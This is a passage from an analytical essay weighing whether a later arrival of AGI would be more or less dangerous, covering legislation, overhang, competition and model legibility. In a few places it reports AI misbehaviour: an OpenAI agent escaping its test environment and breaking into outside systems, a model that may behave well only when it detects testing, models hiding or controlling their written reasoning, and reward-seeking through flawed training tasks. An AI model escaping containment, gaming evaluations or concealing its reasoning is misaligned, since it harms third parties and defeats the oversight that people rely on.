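The next table shows which protections would exist if AGI arrived in the middle of each year. It assumes that existing laws take effect on schedule and, generously, that Congress passes the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027.

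| Protection | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports (three US states) | In force | In force | In force |
| Independent audits (Illinois) | First year | In force | In force |
| Power to restrict or recall a general-purpose model (EU) | In force | In force | In force |
| Duties for high-risk systems (EU) | Partly in force | In force | In force |
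| Emergency halting orders (SAFE AI Act) | In force | In force | In force |
| Government evaluators inside companies, limits on the pace of development (SAFE AI Act) | Not yet | In force | In force |
| Agreement between states to limit frontier AI | None scheduled | None scheduled | None scheduled |

The columns for 2035 and 2050 are identical because everything in the table would be in effect by early 2029. Lawmakers would presumably pass more laws in the 15 years between, but anyone who expects those laws to make AGI safer is relying on legislation that nobody has written yet. The difference between 2028 and 2035 depends mostly on the SAFE AI Act, which may never pass. Without it, the extra seven years would bring only the rest of the EU's high-risk duties and more experience with the rules already in force.

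Experience could matter a lot, because how well a legal power works depends on the people who use it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) considers a rule that developers must have models assessed before release. It concludes that the rule would work only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. A regulator that opened in 2027 would be inexperienced and short of staff in 2028, but could be very good at its job by 2035.

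Laws can also become outdated before advanced AI arrives. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so unless California changes the threshold, a dangerous model could eventually fall below it.

### Testing the trigger hypothesis

According to the trigger hypothesis, governments respond to visible capabilities and incidents rather than preparing as time passes. The response to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fits this fairly well. CSIS describes how OpenAI then called for licensing of powerful models, the EU hurried to rework its AI Act to cover generative AI, and governments met for a summit on AI safety.

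Much of this attention faded. International meetings turned to investment and adoption, and the US federal government began opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The EU's rules lasted, but the EU had started work before ChatGPT existed and so already had a bill to amend.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says a "remarkable shift" in US policy debate began with that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* says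 Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the order.

Under the final order, developers may let officials examine a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, while earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the change as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. Trump had put off signing a broader version on May 21, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final text states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes.

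Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power, an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. To comply, Anthropic had to shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the abilities involved were widely available from other models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

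Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its public release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default.

Within three months of the Mythos announcement, the US government had shut off one company's best models and limited the release of another's. It needed neither years of preparation nor a new law, but it acted through export controls and informal pressure, without a published standard for deciding which models were too dangerous. Stopping releases on the right grounds takes more preparation. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through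 a clear and fair process set out in statute.

### Alarm without legislation

Several more alarms followed in 2026, but none had led to a federal law by early December. During a test in July, an OpenAI agent escaped its restricted environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on July 21. The same day, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

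Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act two days later. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, its core came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that was already seven weeks old. So the incident can't have prompted the original text, though it may have hurried the sponsors. Mythos could have prompted the draft, which appeared about two months after Anthropic's announcement.

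Public alarm rose again in September. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. The White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

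At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The agreement set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

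The California and New York laws are harder to explain by a single trigger. Both states passed them in 2025, before Mythos and without a disaster to respond to. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The governor vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, then signed SB 53 a year later. Time and the earlier failure seem to have helped produce California's law, although legislators in both states were also responding to the attention that followed ChatGPT.

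Alarm seems to speed up executive action a great deal and legislation somewhat, and it is most useful where someone has already drafted a bill. The evidence is limited because AI has become more capable in nearly every year since 2021, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time passing from the effect of more impressive models. A long period without visible progress would be a better test, and some people who expect AGI late also expect such a period.

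### How the trigger hypothesis changes the value of delay

The invented example below shows the chance that Congress has passed a binding frontier AI law by the time AGI arrives. In the first case, Congress has an 8% chance of passing the law each year from 2027. In the second, the alarms of 2026 raise the annual chance to 25% for three years, then attention fades and the chance falls to 3% a year.

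| AGI arrives at the start of | Steady attention | Alarm that fades |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 8% | 25% |
| 2035 | 49% | 64% |
| 2050 | 85% | 77% |

A delay from 2028 to 2035 adds about 40 percentage points whether attention is steady or fades. A further delay to 2050 adds 37 points if attention is steady, but only 13 if it fades. Someone who accepts the trigger hypothesis can therefore still think that AGI would be much more dangerous in 2028 than in 2035, but see much less benefit in waiting until 2050. The Metaculus forecasts of existential risk flatten similarly, though there is no evidence that the forecasters were thinking about legislation.

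New alarms would change the second case, since each could give lawmakers another chance to pass a law. Gradual progress would probably bring more alarms than a sudden breakthrough.

### The panel's forecast of a restricted release

LEAP, the large expert panel described earlier, forecast when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

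Panelists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that AI had already reached a dangerous level. They saw the EU's Article 93 powers as the earliest plausible route. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology rather than whether a company may publish it.

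The survey closed on June 10, two days before the export-control directive. The Forecasting Research Institute said the directive didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The limits on GPT-5.6 came before its public release, so they fit the question more closely, and the institute said it would watch whether they met the criteria. Either way, the panel made its forecast before seeing how readily the US government would intervene, so panelists might give earlier dates now.

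Panelists in the same survey apparently didn't expect governments to wait for a disaster before acting. The median expert's answers imply only a 31% chance by 2035 of the smaller kind of AI disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage), compared with 75% for a restricted release by 2034. Most panelists must therefore have expected capabilities, or smaller incidents, to be enough to prompt action.

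The panel also expected a restriction long before AGI, but restricting one release requires little preparation. A government could delay access to one model for a few weeks, as the US did with Fable 5, and still have no way to handle the next one.

### What years add and take away

With more time, governments can train evaluators, test rules on weaker systems and fix the rules that don't work. This can be slow. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards companies needed to follow them weren't ready. If AGI had arrived in 2026, those rules would not have helped.

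Extra time also lets opponents organize, and legislators can use it to weaken existing protections. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought this clause made it worse than no law. By December, all three main proposals in Congress left stronger state laws in place. A six-month delay in AGI could have meant more protection or less, depending on which version passed.

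With earlier technologies, extra years have sometimes brought better preparation and sometimes not. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. The US banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty with no binding cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The discovery gave them a strong reason to act, and the previous 13 years of research and negotiation helped them work out what to agree on.

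Leaded gasoline had a much longer warning period and a worse result. Public health experts told a US government conference in 1925 that it could poison the public. A committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research, which the industry then largely funded and controlled for about four decades. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people's bodies contained far more lead than was natural. US regulators began reducing lead in gasoline in the 1970s but did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, 71 years after the conference.

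Both substances did their damage gradually, so governments could still prevent much of it after the evidence became clear. Many disasters that led to new institutions also left governments able to prevent later harm. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and flying became safer. A catastrophe caused by AGI might leave no one able to write better rules. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned of a milder version of this problem, in which it may be too late to act on the evidence by the time it is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

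Two people who both expect AGI in 2040 could disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe if one thinks the warnings of 2026 will lead to an agreement like the Montreal Protocol and the other expects industry to influence lawmaking for decades, as it did with lead.

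## Arguments that later arrival could be more dangerous

Extra years can bring better alignment research and better laws, but other conditions can get worse. Two respondents in the 2022 forecasting thread rated the risk higher if AGI arrives late, but gave no reasons. Others have argued that a late AGI could arrive in a world with more spare chips, more groups able to build it and more hostility between those groups. It could also be a kind of system that people understand less well.

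### Altman's case for an early, gradual arrival

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the argument in 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" of the four possible combinations. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The reasoning has four steps:

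1. A slow takeoff gives researchers time to solve safety problems by experiment, and gives society time to adapt.
2. An early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, because there are fewer spare chips to power a sudden jump.
3. An early start also makes it easier for developers to coordinate.
4. AGI is therefore safest if it arrives early and gradually.

One reader suspected that Altman had found reasons for what he already wanted to do. OpenAI did have a commercial interest in moving quickly, but the steps of his argument can be checked separately.

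The first step has the most support. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* points out that hardly anyone ten years earlier had expected language models to become the most powerful AI, which casts doubt on the value of alignment work from before then. If AGI is equally unexpected, most of the useful work will happen in the last few years before it, whether it arrives in five years or fifteen.

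The record since 2023 gives less support to the second step. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026. A broader index of capabilities did not speed up as much, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been after a later start, but the early start did not guarantee a slow takeoff.

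Someone who worries more about competition might prefer the opposite combination, a late arrival with a fast takeoff. Researchers would have more years for technical work, and companies would have less time to push each other into releasing unsafe models.

Altman also wrote that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. Amodei takes a similar position for a different reason. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Both views imply that extra time is most valuable shortly before models become dangerous, so it could have been right to hurry in 2015 and still be right to slow down in 2026.

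### Overhang

The overhang argument starts from the premise that companies keep making chips during a delay. If more chips produce more capable AI, developers can make a large jump in capability once the delay ends, which leaves little time to find and fix failures. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* gives a hypothetical example in which researchers invent language models when 2030s hardware is already available.

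In the invented example below, each year the computing power available for AI doubles and better algorithms make it three times as useful. Effective computing power, which combines the two, therefore normally grows sixfold a year. Governments then ban training stronger models for five years.

| What keeps growing during the ban | Jump when it ends | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 32-fold | 1.9 years |
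| Chips only, at half the usual rate on a log scale | 5.7-fold | 1 year |
| Chips and algorithms | 7,776-fold | 5 years |
| Neither | None | 0 years |

In the first row, the ban still delays AGI. If AGI was three years of normal progress away, it arrives about six years after the ban begins instead of three. But once the ban ends, developers make 1.9 years' worth of progress almost immediately, which leaves only 1.1 years of gradual improvement before AGI. Whether this is safer depends on how much researchers can learn from five extra years with the existing models. If Amodei is right about how much they can learn from today's models, the overhang argument against a pause was stronger in 2023 than it is now.

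Recent evidence suggests that chips alone explain less of AI's progress than many people thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how to measure and limit progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

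If algorithms matter more than chips, a ban that also stops research on algorithms creates a smaller overhang. If the two growth rates in the example were swapped, so that chips tripled each year and algorithms only doubled in efficiency, the jump in the first row would rise from 1.9 years of progress to 3.1. But if a ban covered only large training runs, researchers could keep improving algorithms and nothing would reduce the jump, as the third row shows.

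Stored chips would also speed up later research on algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. With the same labor, 32 times as much computing power would make software progress about 4.8 times as fast. Kaplan likewise considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and later training.

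Some algorithmic gains may also stay hidden until a ban ends. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Researchers limited to small experiments could collect several such techniques without knowing how powerful they would be together.

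Whether a delay would slow chip production depends on what it prevents. Companies buy chips partly to serve customers and partly because they expect better models, so a ban on new models would remove only the second reason. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

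Larsen and Dean's plan would probably keep demand for chips high, and a company could later reverse it. In one of their illustrations, the share of computing power devoted to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Returning to 64% would multiply the computing power for that research by 3.4 and, by Tadepalli's formula, make software progress about 1.7 times as fast. Larsen and Dean say a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy.

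An early AGI would also have an overhang, because its developers would probably have used inefficient algorithms and it might quickly find much better ones. Early arrival reduces the number of spare chips but doesn't remove this second source of sudden progress.

### More groups able to build AGI

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Some therefore argue that if AGI arrives later, more companies and governments will be able to build it, and the risk of catastrophe will depend more on the least careful of them.

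Gaps between developers were already short in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on December 3 the best open model (one with downloadable weights), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which is more directly relevant to catastrophe.

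These figures understate the leaders' advantage because the best closed models have not been released. By August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with nearly the same pretraining loss as Claude Fable 5.2, which was its strongest released model in early December.

A short gap between the best open model and the leader doesn't by itself mean that more developers could build AGI if it arrived later. If the best open model always stays three months behind, it will reach AGI three months after the leader, whether the leader gets there in 2028 or 2040. Raschka's figures don't show the gap steadily narrowing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Ergo was 175.

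Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which suggests that the gap between them is narrowing. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though small errors in either rate would change that figure a lot.

The argument is much stronger when only the leading developers slow down. If they stopped improving their models and everyone else carried on, the best open model could match today's best public models within a few months. After that, the leaders could no longer delay more dangerous models by holding back.

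A pause that applied to everyone would avoid this problem for as long as governments could enforce it. Plan A, an international agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, would make algorithmic advances public while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Readers of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discuss whether Anthropic's low training figures undermine that plan. One concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause couldn't last as long.

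Monitoring would work for much longer if algorithmic progress were slow. Suppose inspectors watch every cluster that could supply at least a tenth of the computing power a dangerous model needs today. If published research makes training three times as efficient each year, an unmonitored cluster could train that model after about two years. If efficiency improves by only 50% a year, it would take nearly six.

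Another reader replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ and newer methods cut that by two-thirds, an equally capable model would still need about 10²⁶. Monitoring could then still be useful for the most capable systems, even if it failed for weaker ones.

Large differences in hardware could also keep the number of builders small. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Horinger, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. With equally efficient chips and software, a training run that took one week in Tennessee would take about 14 weeks in Horinger. But this compares two sites rather than two countries, and China's best open model was only about three months behind despite the shortage of chips.

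Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. If so, fewer organizations might be able to build AGI in 2030 than in 2027.

Competition is also a problem for Altman's argument, because a slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up. The Global Priorities Project expected a slow takeoff to attract perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before, but also to leave many groups with advanced AI. It was unsure whether having many such groups would be good or bad overall, but in the race model described earlier, more teams can increase the danger.

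### Less careful leaders and sharper rivalry

Some people want AGI soon because they think today's leading developers are more careful than those who might replace them. There is some evidence that today's developers are careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access similar to that of their own employees. In November 2026, Anthropic also announced that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

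But six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems also makes the present leaders look less dependable. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The argument holds only if the present leaders are careful enough to build AGI safely now, not just more careful than their likely successors.

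The same reasoning applies to countries. In 2023, some supporters of short timelines thought that if the boom in language models had come ten years later, China would have been a stronger competitor. Coordination would then have been harder, because American companies can make a deal with each other more easily than governments can. A delay of a few months would change the balance between countries much less than a delay of 30 years.

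In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) agrees that the American lead over China is short but concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the lead allowed.

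Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He still wants to slow improvement and seek global coordination where possible. Neither he nor Lifland treats rivalry with China as a reason to hurry toward AGI.

A war during the delay could make an agreement much harder to reach, leave both sides unwilling to admit inspectors, and give armed forces more control over AI development. These are reasons to expect a higher risk after a war, but a long delay doesn't necessarily make war more likely, because a race to build AGI might also cause one.

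### AI that is harder to understand

Today's leading models write out some of their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people notice when a model plans to cheat or deceive. If researchers replace these models with a different design during a delay, AGI might do most of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. Work on current models might then apply poorly to the new ones.

But this advantage is already weakening without any delay to AGI, as the evidence on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 showed. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked, and OpenAI found that as models' pretraining loss falls, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. If readable reasoning disappears because models become more capable, a later AGI date would not make the problem worse, and faster progress would bring it sooner.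 Kaplan adds that the models used to monitor other models can also improve.

A delay matters more if it changes how developers build AI. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but argues that pretraining loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits.

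However, this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. A strict limit on pretraining could therefore push companies to start from smaller models and use much more intense reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a mistake in one of the thousands of training tasks can teach a model to seek high scores in the wrong way.

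Anthropic has some preliminary evidence that larger pretrained models are easier to align. Among four models that went through the later stages of training together, scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also appeared most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the test. Four models from one company are too few to establish that larger models are easier to align, but the risk Kaplan describes applies to any slowdown that restricts one method and leaves another unrestricted.

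### Other dangers during the wait

A helpful AGI might prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so each year without one leaves humanity exposed to those risks. This argument holds only if AGI is safe enough to help and powerful enough to reduce the other risks. On the earlier estimates, this exposure would outweigh the benefit of preparing for AGI only if the other risks were large or alignment research were very slow.

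The risk of misuse could grow during a delay, because existing AI can help people do harm. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the current risks of misuse. A pause on new models wouldn't remove the ones people have already downloaded, and criminals could keep finding new uses for them. Defenders could use the same years to repair software and improve disease surveillance, so a pause would not necessarily favor attackers.

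### Three meanings of longer timelines

People who expect AGI to arrive later may think that it is harder to build, that developers will agree to pause, or that war or a shortage will hold them back. The arguments above apply differently in each case.

If AGI is harder because it needs far more computing power, few groups may be able to afford it, and progress may remain gradual. If it is harder because researchers lack one important idea, chips could accumulate for decades until someone finds it, and many groups might then be able to use it at once. In either case, society can't choose to build the easier, earlier AGI that Altman preferred, because it isn't possible.

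A voluntary pause gives people more control over the conditions under which advanced AI arrives. They can use the time for alignment research, limit chip production and plan a gradual restart. But a pause can fail, putting developers who cheated ahead and leaving a large stock of chips ready for use.

A chip shortage, from war or another cause, might reduce the overhang. An earthquake that caused a shortage could slow AI progress without making countries more hostile, while a war that destroyed chip factories would probably also interrupt research and damage trust.

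The invented example below uses the earlier model, in which the chance that alignment remains unsolved is e^(−T/20), where T is the number of useful years of alignment research at the normal rate. Without a delay, AGI arrives after five such years, so the chance is 78%. Each row adds a ten-year delay. In the unfavorable pause, a stock of unused chips brings AGI within one year after the delay instead of five.

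| Cause of the delay | Favorable case | Unsolved | Unfavorable case | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is harder to build | Existing research still applies (T = 15) | 47% | A new design makes earlier work useless and leads to AGI within a year (T = 1) | 95% |
| Voluntary pause | Research doubles during the pause, then five normal years follow (T = 25) | 29% | Research falls to a quarter of its normal rate, then AGI arrives within a year (T = 3.5) | 84% |
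| War or shortage | Chips are scarce, but alignment research continues (T = 15) | 47% | War stops research for ten years, then rivalry halves it for five (T = 2.5) | 88% |

All three causes of delay can lower or raise the risk. In the unfavorable cases, AGI arrives about six to ten years later than it otherwise would have, but after fewer useful years of research. Someone can therefore believe that alignment needs more time and still expect a particular delay to make AGI more dangerous.
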